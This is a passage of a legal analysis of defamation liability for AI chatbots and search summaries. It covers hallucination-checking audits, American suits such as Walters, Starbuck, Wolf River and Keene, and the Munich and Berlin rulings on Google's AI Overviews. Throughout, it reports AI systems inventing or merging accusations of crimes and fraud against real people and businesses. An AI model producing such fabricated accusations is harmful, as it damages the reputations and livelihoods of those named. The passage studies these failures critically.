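HallOumi, the free Oumi program that Agnoli and colleagues used, made different errors. Its verdicts matched people's on 81 of 100 statements. As a filter, it would have removed 30 of the 33 statements that people judged unsupported by the cited pages, but also 16 of the 67 that they judged supported. Webb reports a much better result for a newer version, with no false positives and about 3% false negatives, but the hand-checked sample contained only 25 Overviews and Oumi was testing its own product.

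Whether a developer should accept HallOumi's kind of error depends on what the sentence claims. Losing a quarter of the supported statements would ruin a general search summary. That loss might be acceptable for statements that accuse private people of crimes, though homeowners would then miss some accurate warnings.

These audits ran after publication and weren't designed to measure how much work it would take to check an answer while a user waits. The study by Xu and colleagues gives some idea. Its average Overview contained about 13 claims and cited about eight pages, and a second model would have to read all of those pages to check the claims. A developer could reduce this work by checking only sentences that accuse a named person of something.

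### Sorting the answer about Tasker

A check of this kind would pass the rain complaint and stop the fraud sentence, but it might also pass the licence sentence. A checker that splits answers into single facts would turn that sentence into two claims, that Orrin Tasker owns Tasker Roofing and that Orrin Tasker lost his contractor's licence in 2019. One page clearly supports the first claim and another the second, but the pages are about two different men with the same name. Checking each claim separately would miss this, though the checker might catch it by comparing the states the two men live in.

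A check also needs the pages as they were when the system read them. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) tested ten search-connected models on 11,200 questions each and could retrieve only 58.3% of the pages they cited while following the websites' rules on automated access. Pages also change. Xu and colleagues found that weather forecasts often seemed unsupported because the cited page had changed before they collected it. Tasker should therefore save the cited pages on the day he sees the answer, and a court may need the developer's copies of any he doesn't save.

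With that evidence, a court could classify the answer sentence by sentence, as the *Roommates.com* majority did with the parts of a website, provided somebody had checked which Orrin Tasker each page was about. Paraphrases would still be difficult, because a judge would have to decide whether the new wording made the accusation worse. Even if the sources supported most of the rest of the answer, that wouldn't help the developer with the sentence about fraud.

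## What American defamation suits over invented claims have decided

No American court has yet gone through a chatbot's answer in a libel case and decided who provided each sentence. The few suits so far have mostly been about whether anyone would have believed the answer and whether the company was at fault. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, June 2026) counted the eighth and ninth filed in American courts. Only *Walters v. OpenAI* seems to have reached a judgment based on evidence.

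### An embezzlement that never happened

In May 2023, a journalist named Fred Riehl was reporting on a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted parts of the foundation's complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately, and then gave it a link to the whole document. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't go online and, according to AEI, that it had no information about the period when the foundation filed the complaint. When Riehl entered the link again, ChatGPT described a different lawsuit, about a treasurer who had embezzled the foundation's money. When he tried once more, it named the treasurer as Mark Walters.

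Walters hosts two syndicated radio programmes and was a media spokesman for the foundation. He wasn't its treasurer or a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, doubted the claim and established within 90 minutes that it was false. Riehl never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

OpenAI didn't raise the question of authorship, which should have been easy to answer because the real complaint contained no such accusation. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* lists the arguments in the company's motion to dismiss: Riehl had not understood the statement as defamatory, ChatGPT's output was not a publication, and Walters was a public figure who couldn't show actual malice. Judge Tracie Cason denied that motion in January 2024 without giving reasons. After discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, OpenAI moved for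 summary judgment. Cason granted it on 19 May 2025, finding no factual dispute that needed a trial.

In Georgia, a plaintiff must show that readers could reasonably understand the statement as "describing actual facts" about the plaintiff, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Cason therefore first asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the output. Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before, had read OpenAI's repeated warnings, and had just learned that ChatGPT couldn't open the document it then claimed to summarise. Cason concluded that such a reader would have checked the claim before believing it, and added that Riehl hadn't believed it.

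This part of the ruling depends heavily on who Riehl was. The homeowner who asks about Tasker Roofing has no copy of the relevant records, doesn't sit on the firm's board, and gets no message that the chatbot failed to open a page. The two readers share only the general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would sometimes invent things. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, or liability without fault, because no amount of care would satisfy it. She wanted evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and Walters had offered none. Her answer seems right, since every newspaper publisher also knows that it will print some errors. But a plaintiff could still argue that the developer should have taken a specific precaution. Tasker, for example, could have an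 expert testify that the developer should have made its model decline to answer when its answers to the same question disagreed, or should have checked accusations against their sources.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that comparing OpenAI to its industry is difficult because the company is so large that it more or less sets the industry's standard and will therefore always meet it. In ordinary accident cases, a judge can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), for example, a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for lacking working radio receivers, though few tugs carried them. The Georgia test that Cason applied measures conduct against the skill that members of a profession normally exercise, which leaves less room to argue that the whole industry is careless.

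Walters would have lost even if he had proved negligence. His programme drew an audience of 1.2 million in each 15-minute segment, so Cason treated him as a public figure who had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) had already opened its statement of facts with a heading about his national fame. The company's expert testified that its efforts to reduce errors were industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut this.

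Walters also had no damages to recover. He admitted under oath that the output hadn't harmed him, and he couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, as the ABA Journal reported. With a sceptical reader, an unrebutted expert and no injury, the case was very weak, so it is a poor guide to how a stronger one would end.

### Twenty-two accusations and two letters

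Robby Starbuck, the activist suing Google in Delaware, had complained to the company before he sued. His first suit, in April 2025, was against Meta, whose chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) contrasted Meta's chatbot, which composes original text that feels authored although no human wrote it, with older voice assistants that retrieve fixed answers. Meta settled in August 2025, before a judge considered this difference, and took Starbuck on as an adviser on political bias in its AI.

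Starbuck's dispute with Google began in 2023, when its chatbot Bard allegedly tied him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. He complained on X that December, naming Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024, she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck later sent letters dated 31 July and 12 August 2025, which reached Google's legal department.

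The 22 outputs in Starbuck's complaint against Google all date from between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Google's AI products allegedly stated that he had abused a fictitious ex-wife, raped a minor, and shot a man in the leg with a 9mm handgun. Four of the outputs placed him at the Capitol riot. Starbuck sought $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. A Google spokesperson replied that the issues mostly concerned errors in Bard that the company had addressed in 2023, but that can't fully explain outputs from 2025.

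Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. Adams denied the motion on 24 July 2026. At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win. Federal courts apply a stricter test, whether the claim is plausible, so a federal judge might have dismissed some of what she allowed to proceed.

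As evidence of publication, Starbuck alleges that Google's AI told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 different users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe this claim while rejecting what the chatbot had said about the crimes it attributed to him. Adams answered that Google was asking her to assume that its AI's statements were never true. She thought it possible that the system tracked its users and had reported the number correctly.

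The model's count of past readers could be right, but that is unlikely, because a model can't count them unless someone gives it the usage records. Google's records should give a much better idea of who saw what. Starbuck also alleges that two people approached him about things they had seen, but he doesn't name them, and his lawyer conceded that finding them could become a problem later. There is just as much reason to doubt the model's alleged statement that Google deliberately engineered it to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams allowed that allegation too, while calling the theory "sensational".

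Google relied heavily on *Walters*. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports that the company told the court Starbuck hadn't named "a single person who was actually misled". Adams replied that Delaware law requires only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, not that the reader believed it. Cason had ruled in Georgia on whether a *reasonable* reader could have believed the output, but she did so after discovery, with evidence of what Riehl knew and which warnings he had seen. Adams had no such evidence of what Google's disclaimer said at the time, how prominent it was, or whether the people who read about Starbuck saw it, and she declined to take Google's word for it.

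She also found that the plaintiffs' theories of fault differed. Walters had argued that OpenAI marketed a tool it knew to be unreliable, while Starbuck alleged that Google designed its AI to defame him and ignored his letters.

The damages argument was about which state's law applied. Google argued that Tennessee's did and that courts there do not presume harm to a plaintiff's reputation. Adams found that Starbuck's claim survived under either state's law, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury and Starbuck had said he feared that someone would attack him or his family.

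None of this settled whose speech the outputs were, and footnote 60 of the opinion leaves open even whether an AI's output can be defamatory. Adams was describing Starbuck's allegation when she wrote in the introduction of AI tools "allegedly employed to effectuate the defamatory ends of their makers", a phrase that sounds as if it treats the developer as the speaker.

### What the people at the company knew

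Actual malice is difficult to apply to a model because it depends on what somebody knew or suspected about a statement. The Volokh Conspiracy says the relevant knowledge is Google's as a company, not its AI's. Adams applied a narrower rule, under which the plaintiff must prove actual malice by the particular people in the organisation who were responsible for the publication. At trial the proof must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases.

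That rule goes back to *Sullivan*. The New York Times had published an advertisement with factual errors, some of which were contradicted by news stories in its own files. The Supreme Court held that having the stories on file didn't mean the Times knew the advertisement was false, because the people responsible for the advertisement hadn't checked the files. Similarly, a training corpus might include a licensing board's page showing that Tasker's licence is valid, but that doesn't mean anyone at the developer knows it.

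At a newspaper, the responsible people are usually the reporter and the editor, but nobody at a developer approves individual sentences, so the responsible people might be the staff who handle complaints, the team that decides how the model talks about real people, or the executives who chose to release it. Google argued that telling its lawyers was not the same as telling its engineers. Adams noted that there was almost no case law on the point and that managing such a system is a team effort, and she would not rule out the legal department before discovery.

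Until someone complains about a false output, a public figure will struggle to show that the developer was reckless. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), recklessness requires more than carelessness. The defendant must have had serious doubts about whether the statement was true, which is hard to prove if the developer didn't know the statement existed. *Walters* is consistent with this, since Cason didn't treat OpenAI's general awareness of hallucinations as knowledge about Walters.

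Courts often infer malice from other evidence, and Adams listed several kinds, including a motive to harm the plaintiff and a story so improbable that only a reckless person would publish it. She also counted Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI fabricated sources, since courts have treated fabrication as a sign of malice. That inference makes sense for reporters, who know that a quotation they invented is false, but much less sense for a model. If nobody at Google knew about the fabricated source, it is evidence that the system performed badly and only weak evidence of anyone's state of mind.

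A complaint is evidence of what a publisher knew, and it probably matters more for a chatbot than for a newspaper. Courts judge a newspaper's knowledge as of the day it printed the story. If the newspaper learns of the error a week later and refuses to retract, the refusal is only indirect evidence of what it knew when it printed, and the Court in *Sullivan* found the Times's failure to retract insufficient to show actual malice. A chatbot writes a new answer each time somebody asks. If Tasker complains on Monday and the model repeats the accusation to a new reader on Friday, the company had the complaint before Friday's statement.

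The contents of the complaint then matter. Starbuck's letters arrived before all 22 outputs, so they can't have quoted them, though they may have described earlier answers that made the same accusations. Adams, who didn't have the letters, said only that they might have identified the same accusations and reached the right people, who might then have done nothing. A letter about the Capitol riot would be good evidence on the four outputs that repeated that claim, but much weaker evidence on the handgun story, unless people at Google had concluded by then that nothing its AI wrote about Starbuck was reliable.

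In *Keene v. Google*, a case in federal court in Illinois, James Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews displayed a statement in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Keene had gone to prison for a drug offence and earned early release by befriending a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall, for the FBI, a story that Apple TV dramatised as *Black Bird*. Hall is serving a life sentence, so the system may have merged the two men. Keene complained twice in May and again after a further statement in June. He alleges that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error" by its AI.

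Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the suit go ahead in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, Keene is a limited public figure, so he has to prove actual malice, and in October he filed an amended complaint listing newer statements. On 15 June 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, an AI Overview allegedly stated again that he was serving life without parole. If he can prove that, he has a strong argument that Google knew the statement was false. In September 2026, another Overview allegedly called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Google wouldn't have learned from his complaints about the murders that this was wrong, particularly since he does have a drug conviction.

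Google could reply that it knew about the error but had no way to correct it inside the model. It made a similar argument against Starbuck, saying his complaint should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no authority for requiring that. The argument may do better at trial, but a company that can't correct its model's answers about a person can usually block them.

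An ignored complaint would also help Tasker prove negligence, which is probably all he needs to recover for harm he can document. It would matter even more if he sought punitive damages or damages presumed without proof of loss, because under *Gertz* even a private figure must prove actual malice to get those, at least when the statement concerns a matter of public interest.

### Wolf River and the merged pages

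The plaintiff most like Tasker is Wolf River Electric, which installs solar panels in Minnesota. In September 2024, its employees found an AI Overview falsely stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company for misleading customers and hiding fees. The company's complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025) goes through the pages Google cited and sets out what each one lacked.

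The cited pages included the attorney general's announcement of a 2022 suit and a local radio station's article about it. Both named other solar businesses but did not mention Wolf River. Google also cited customer reviews and a newspaper article about hidden fees in solar sales, none of which reported a suit against the company. The system most likely combined pages about Wolf River with pages about a lawsuit against its competitors. That would make the accusation a merged sentence, like the claim about Tasker's licence, though some details appear to have no source. One Overview dated the suit to 2022 and another to March 2024. A third implied that Wolf River had been part of a settlement that returned more than $300,000 to consumers.

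Google's search box also suggested queries such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit". Google says such suggestions reflect real searches, so other users may have supplied the word "lawsuit", and they may have searched for it because they had read an earlier Overview. Either way, a customer who clicked on the suggestion didn't come up with the leading question, which makes it harder for Google to blame the customer's prompt.

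Unlike Walters, Wolf River can point to lost business. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the company's sales staff noticed cancellations in late 2024, and former customers said they had read about the supposed case on Google. Wolf River put its losses for that year at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google will presumably ask how many of the customers left for other reasons.

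The only reported ruling is about which court should hear the case. Google had 30 days to move it to federal court after learning how much money was at stake. Judge Jeffrey Bryan found that Google had learned this from a letter in March 2025 but waited until June, so he sent the case back to state court in January 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) argues that the claim is considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of financial loss. If the case goes to trial, the Minnesota court may have to decide what a careful developer would have done. Cason did not have to decide this because Walters offered no evidence on it.

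In *Battle v. Microsoft*, the aerospace educator Jeffery Battle alleged that Bing confused him with a convicted man of similar name. The case could have decided whether a developer is responsible for combining two accurate records, but in October 2024 the federal court in Maryland paused it and sent it to arbitration, a private process that sets no precedent. If Tasker opens a chatbot account to see what it writes about him, the company may argue that he accepted its terms, including any arbitration clause.

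The newest suits, by Sergii Grybniak against Google and X, are about exaggeration. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, had accused Grybniak of selling crypto tokens fraudulently and without registering them. A court ruled against him on registration but left the fraud allegations for trial, and he then settled without admitting anything. X's chatbot, Grok, allegedly stated that, according to both the SEC and a federal court, he had committed securities fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy observes that only the part about the SEC seems true.

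In Grybniak's suit, someone else did make the accusation, and the model allegedly added a judge's authority to it. This is similar to a chatbot dropping the word "alleges" from a customer's complaint about Tasker. Claims of this kind are familiar from suits against newspapers, so a court could probably handle this one without a new theory of authorship. Grybniak says the statements continued after he reported them.

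### Whether anyone believes the warnings

Google has argued in Illinois as well that its disclaimers prevent ordinary users from taking an AI Overview as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). If a general notice were enough, no chatbot that carried one could defame anybody and, according to Goldman's blog, this kind of lawsuit would be pointless. Durkin didn't accept the argument at the outset, because the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared.

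The argument has some basis, because a reader who knows that a source is unreliable should believe it less, as Riehl did. But a notice that appears under every answer doesn't help a reader tell a false accusation from an accurate one. The message that ChatGPT couldn't open Riehl's link was far more useful, because it concerned the answer he was about to get. A court could give weight to specific warnings like that without letting a standing notice excuse every false answer.

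There is also some evidence that readers believe these answers despite the notices. According to Wolf River's complaint, a customer with a $150,000 contract asked the company about the lawsuit in March 2025 and cancelled even after the chief executive explained that it didn't exist. This is one side's account of one customer, but Walters lacked evidence of this kind. The Munich court also rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly, as Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW.

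A disclaimer may be more useful to a developer in contesting fault. Cason treated OpenAI's warnings, along with its work on reducing errors, as part of its effort to avoid misleading people. That seems reasonable for mistakes the company doesn't know about. But once the company knows a particular accusation is false, a general notice that its AI "may include mistakes" does little to show good faith.

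### The missing Section 230 defence

None of the reported rulings in these suits applies Section 230, and neither OpenAI's motion to dismiss in *Walters* nor Google's in *Starbuck* relied on it. The omission is striking because internet companies have invoked the statute for decades. One guess is that OpenAI and Google agree with Volokh, who discussed in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) why the statute does not protect AI-generated content. Another is that they want to avoid a ruling that they create what their models write, since other plaintiffs would cite it against them.

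Google can still plead the defence in the Starbuck case, because it doesn't have to raise every defence in a motion to dismiss. The defence might be stronger in Wolf River's suit, where Google could at least point to real pages about a real lawsuit. The closest American ruling so far on who creates a model's text is *Bouck v. Meta*, which was about advertisements.

Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (February 2026) reported that early results favoured developers. Google has since lost two motions to dismiss, at least in part, though neither ruling means that a plaintiff has proved a claim.

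| Case and plaintiff | System | Latest known stage | Grounds of the ruling or outcome | Was authorship decided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*: radio host, public figure | ChatGPT | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | No reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have believed it; no proof of fault; no damages | No. Cason compared OpenAI to a "reasonable publisher" without examining the point |
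| *Battle v. Microsoft*: aerospace educator | Bing | Sent to arbitration, October 2024 | Agreement to arbitrate | No |
| *Starbuck v. Meta*: activist | Meta AI | Settled, August 2025 | No ruling | No |
| *Starbuck v. Google*: activist, treated as a public figure for the motion | Bard, Gemini and related products | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 | Adequate allegations of publication, actual malice and damages | No. Google assumed for the motion that output can be defamatory |
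| *Wolf River Electric v. Google*: solar company, apparently a private figure | AI Overviews | Returned to Minnesota state court, January 2026 | Google missed the deadline for moving the case | No |
| *Keene v. Google*: author, limited public figure | AI Overviews | Part of the suit allowed to proceed, September 2026; amended complaint, October 2026 | Whether a disclaimer appeared was in dispute | No reported ruling on it |
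| *Grybniak v. Google* and *v. X*: crypto entrepreneur | Google's AI and Grok | Reported as newly filed, June 2026 | No reported ruling | No |

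## Why courts in Munich and Berlin classified the same Google feature differently

Two German courts have considered whether AI output is the developer's own content, a question American judges haven't yet reached in a libel case. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held that an AI Overview was Google's own content. On 1 June, a regional court in Berlin held that Google's AI answers were a new format for search results and that Google hadn't adopted their content as its own. Both courts were deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a fast order that forbids something without a full trial.

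The courts reached different outcomes mostly because the cases were about different wrongs. The Munich plaintiffs were two publishers that an Overview had linked to subscription scams. In the Berlin case, a perfume company objected to seeing its trademarks next to cheap imitations. The judges also disagreed about what readers think an Overview is and how much Google controls the text.

### Direct and indirect interference

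German law lets the victim of a damaging falsehood demand that a *Störer*, or interferer, stop. The Munich court, LG München I (2026), noted that this claim doesn't depend on fault, so Tasker would not have to prove what anyone at the company knew or neglected to do. But it would only get him an order against repeating the statement. To recover his lost income, he would have to show at least negligence.

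A direct interferer causes the harm by its own conduct. An indirect interferer deliberately contributes to it, for example by supporting something that another person does, although it could legally have prevented this. German courts have long treated search engines as indirect interferers, liable only after somebody notifies them of a manifest violation, according to Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*

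A company loses that more lenient treatment if it adopts other people's content as its own (*Zu-eigen-Machen*). Judges ask whether a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, would think the company had visibly taken responsibility for the content, and they are supposed to be cautious about finding that it has. Readers will attribute the customer's complaint about the rain to the customer if a website lists it among its user reviews, but to the site if it prints the same words under the heading "Our verdict".

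The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had already ruled on two of Google's older features. One was autocomplete, which had suggested words such as "fraud" alongside a businessman's name. In 2013 (VI ZR 269/12), the court held that Google was responsible for these suggestions in principle because its own program had processed users' queries and formed the combinations. But Google normally had to act only once it learned of a possible violation. A German court can therefore treat words as a company's own product and still make liability depend on notice.

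In 2018 (VI ZR 489/16), the same court ruled on ordinary search results in a case about links to forum posts that attacked a couple. It said nobody could reasonably expect a search engine to check every page before listing it. The internet would be practically unusable without search engines, and Google usually has no contact with the people who write the pages. Google therefore had to act only after receiving specific notice of a violation that was obvious at first glance. Google wanted the Munich court to apply this standard to AI Overviews.

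### An answer that began with "Yes"

The first publisher in the Munich case runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The second, its subsidiary, publishes books and magazines under the name GeraMond. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). In January 2026, searches for the shop's name with that word produced Overviews that began with "Yes". One described the business as known for dubious practices, listed the features of the supposed scam, and advised readers how to respond.

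The first source the Overviews cited was a law firm's warning about other companies. It didn't mention the publishers, who swore in an affidavit that they had no connection with those companies. Google offered no real evidence of a connection. The system had apparently merged information about separate businesses, much as the chatbot merged two men called Orrin Tasker.

The publishers' lawyers e-mailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

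In court, Google said it only displayed other people's information automatically and could at most be an indirect interferer. It argued that the complaints had not revealed an obvious violation, because it could not know whether the publishers had ties to the other companies. It also submitted bad reviews from customers who had paid for subscriptions and not received them, and noted that the disputed text no longer appeared.

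The judges first considered the form of the text. An ordinary results page shows links and short excerpts, but the Overviews answered the query in their own words and arranged the material under headings that none of the linked pages used. The court added that Google had to accept responsibility for the results because it had introduced the AI and only it could influence the AI's algorithms. This second reason can't justify the decision alone, since Google also controls the algorithms that rank ordinary search results.

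The court put more weight on the claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the other companies or included an accusation that they frequently changed their names. The adoption test hardly matters for these claims, because a company can only adopt a statement that somebody else has made. This reasoning is close to Volokh's argument about Section 230, although the German court reached its conclusion without a statute that defines a content provider.

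The judges then explained why the two older rulings didn't help Google. A search engine can't easily check whether a stranger's page is true, but Google could compare an Overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. The feature also isn't necessary for using the internet, because the list of links already makes the information manageable. Autocomplete suggests a question, whereas the Overview had formulated an answer.

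The argument about checking holds for the false connection, which comparing the Overview with its sources would have exposed. It is weaker when a source page is itself false and the Overview repeats it accurately, because the comparison would reveal no error.

### Links, cautious readers and the missing defendant

Google also argued that the links showed users where the information came from, and that users know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a person who makes a false statement doesn't escape liability just because readers could discover the error through further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers. If a front-page headline makes a complete statement, the publisher is responsible for it even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. Courts apply the same rule to short teasers on websites.

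The Overviews were also complete statements and contained no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to distrust it and read all the links. In *Walters*, by contrast, Cason counted OpenAI's warnings in the company's favour.

The court's last argument was that requiring Google to act only on obvious violations could leave victims with nobody to sue. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages over a claim those pages didn't contain, and Google could ignore any falsehood that took some investigation to expose. This is a strong reason not to apply the 2018 standard to invented and merged statements, but it doesn't justify making Google answer for a customer's false review, because the victim can still sue the customer.

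For these reasons, the court held that Google was a direct interferer and could not rely on the hosting privilege in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act. The privilege would not have prevented an injunction anyway, because Article 6 leaves courts free to order a service to end a violation. The privilege would matter more if the publishers claimed damages.

Google was both the developer and the deployer, so the court didn't have to decide which of the two is responsible when they are different companies.

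### What Google had to do after the complaint

A direct interferer is normally liable from the moment it makes the statement. Yet the court said it might be worth considering whether Google should have to check an Overview's content only after someone had pointed out a possible violation. It didn't need to decide this, because the publishers had already complained by e-mail and through the form. So the judgment doesn't firmly establish that Google is liable for an error before anyone reports it.

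The judges were clearer about what Google must do after a complaint. They saw no reason to limit Google's duty to obvious violations, since it could compare the Overview with its sources, which it had not done even after the notices. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this part of the judgment may affect search companies more than the finding about whose content the Overview was. That seems right for complaints like Tasker's, because a letter saying that a different Orrin Tasker lost his licence gives the company something specific to check, even if the mistake isn't obvious from the answer.

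By the time of the judgment, searches were producing different Overviews. Some included an express warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm that appeared in a similar context. Google said there was no danger of repetition because revision through machine learning had removed the disputed text. The court disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the statements returned and, even on its own account, could not rule out their return.

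The new wording shows that the system could produce text that distinguished the businesses, but not that Google had fixed the cause, since the answers vary from one search to the next. This kind of correction also has the drawback of still putting the accusation next to the person's name, as when a chatbot accurately tells the homeowner not to confuse Tasker with a man who lost his licence.

### Bad reviews in new words

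The Munich judgment also covers statements that may have had a source. The Overview claimed that the publishers ignored letters, couldn't be reached by phone, failed to unlock digital content and demanded payment from customers who had already paid. Google pointed to customer reviews and forum posts with similar complaints.

Because these claims could seriously damage a business, Google had to show that they were probably true. Anonymous reviews weren't enough, and Google didn't show that it or its AI had checked them. The court rejected the argument that Google had merely made other people's reviews available. It held that Google had adopted the complaints, at least where it had turned them into statements that didn't appear in those words in the reviews.

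Treating a change of wording as enough for adoption goes further than the rest of the reasoning requires. It would make nearly every generated summary the company's own content, even a faithful one, and the Federal Court's advice to be cautious about adoption would then have little effect. The decision could have rested on the narrower ground that the Overview presented individual customers' complaints as general facts about the publishers. That added to what the reviews said, much as a chatbot adds to its source when it drops the word "alleges".

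For Tasker, the difference concerns the complaint about the rain, which the chatbot copied word for word. The court's remark about new wording therefore doesn't apply directly. But the sentence appeared without quotation marks or the customer's name, so under the ordinary adoption test, a judge could decide that the homeowner would take it as the chatbot's own finding. With quotation marks and a link, the company could better argue that it had only passed on a review.

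The court classified the sentence about being known for dubious practices as an opinion, because its factual and evaluative parts couldn't be separated. German law gives opinions stronger protection than false statements of fact, but this one was based on the false connection with other companies. The court also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm had generated the opinion and nobody had formed it as a conviction. It saw the feature mainly as part of Google's business.

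This reasoning combines two views that American writers usually keep apart. The statement was Google's for liability purposes, but it had a weaker claim to free-speech protection because it didn't express anyone's belief. Salib would probably accept the second view. Google could object that it bears a speaker's responsibility without all of a speaker's rights. The objection has some force, but the weaker protection mattered here only when the court balanced the two sides' interests, and the false facts already weighed against Google.

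The court rejected some of the publishers' requests. It refused to ban the claim that they worked with a certain debt collector, because using a debt collector isn't especially disgraceful and they hadn't provided evidence that the claim was false. It also refused to ban an accusation of dubious selling and debt collection, because the Overviews hadn't made it. Readers might have inferred it, but Google wasn't responsible for everything readers could infer. The publishers together had to pay a fifth of the court costs.

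### Perfume imitations in Berlin

The Berlin claimant belongs to a group that makes branded perfumes. People who asked Google for "Duftzwillinge" (scent twins) of a particular perfume received a text that listed sellers of imitations and linked to their websites. These texts appeared in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, a part of Google Search where users can ask the AI follow-up questions. Advertisements for branded perfumes and imitations sometimes appeared above the Overview.

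The company suing in Berlin made many of the arguments that had succeeded in Munich. It said Google had created new content, controlled the algorithms and presented the results prominently without distancing itself from them. But it sued under European trademark law, which prohibits certain *uses* of a protected name. According to the Berlin court (LG Berlin II, 2026), a company uses a trademark only if it actively controls the use and the name forms part of its own commercial communication.

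The EU's Court of Justice had applied that test to Google in 2010. Advertisers could pay to have their ads appear when someone searched for a competitor's trademark. The court held that the advertisers were using the trademarks, and that Google merely provided the technical conditions for that use, even though it stored the trademarks and made money from them. In a 2022 ruling about a marketplace that sold its own goods alongside other traders' goods, the court asked whether an ordinary user might think the marketplace itself was selling the trademarked goods.

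The Berlin judges thought it far-fetched that users would associate Google's search service with the perfumes in this way. They found that a reasonably attentive user recognises an Overview as a summary of search results and doesn't expect Google to create its own content. The links, excerpts and preview images make this clear, as does the Overview's position above the ordinary results. In the court's view, Google didn't need to add a disclaimer, and the result would be the same even if the AI didn't expressly refer to its source.

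They also found that Google had no decisive influence on what the answers said. The content depended on which published information matched the user's query, based on patterns the AI had recognised. The perfume company had offered no evidence that Google favoured its advertisers' websites. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* calls this finding shaky, because Google chooses the model, sets its parameters and decides how to structure and display the answers.

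The criticism is fair if "influence" means influence over the system, but the judges apparently meant influence over the choice of a particular seller. Even so, they had trouble distinguishing their case from a 2018 ruling in which the Federal Court of Justice held the operator of a shopping site's internal search responsible for using a trademark. That operator had also selected results automatically, by analysing customers' behaviour. The better distinction is probably that the shopping site used the trademark in its own sales communication, while Google wasn't selling perfume.

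The claim under unfair competition law failed for a related reason. The perfume company and Google weren't competitors, because one sold perfume and the other ran a search engine. Google could still have been liable for promoting the imitators' business, but the judges found that any benefit to the imitators was a side effect. Google wasn't paid to name them in the answers and had no contract with them to do so. The advertisements were separate from the generated text.

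The Berlin court did not find that Google had limited liability as an indirect contributor, although The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* says it did. The perfume company had expressly said that its case was not about whether Google failed to act after learning of other people's violations, so the court had no reason to define Google's duties after notice.

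### Whether the judgments conflict

SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), another law firm's commentary, concludes that the decisions don't necessarily contradict each other. Their results are compatible because being the author of a text is different from using a trademark commercially. For example, a newspaper that writes a false article about a perfume is responsible for the article, but it doesn't become a user of the trademark by mentioning the perfume's name.

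The two cases also differed in whether the sources supported the AI's answer. The Munich Overview connected businesses that no linked page connected, while the Berlin one summarised websites that did compare the branded perfumes with imitations. The Berlin court therefore didn't have to decide what happens if the AI invents a seller or falsely accuses one of fraud. Its statement that the AI's answer depends on third-party information would make little sense in those cases.

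The remaining disagreement is easier to see if the two courts swap cases. The Munich judges could have called the perfume list Google's own content and still dismissed the trademark claim. In the publishers' case, the Berlin judges would not have needed to find any commercial use of a name. They could have held Google liable for the false connection because nobody else had made it.

The courts disagree about whether a faithful summary in new words is Google's own content. The Munich court treated reworded reviews as statements that Google had adopted, whereas the Berlin court thought users would recognise a summary as other people's information. A paraphrase of the complaint about Tasker's roof would therefore be Google's own content under the Munich court's reasoning, but probably not under the Berlin court's. The different legal claims don't fully explain the disagreement, because the Berlin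 court also used the language of adoption.

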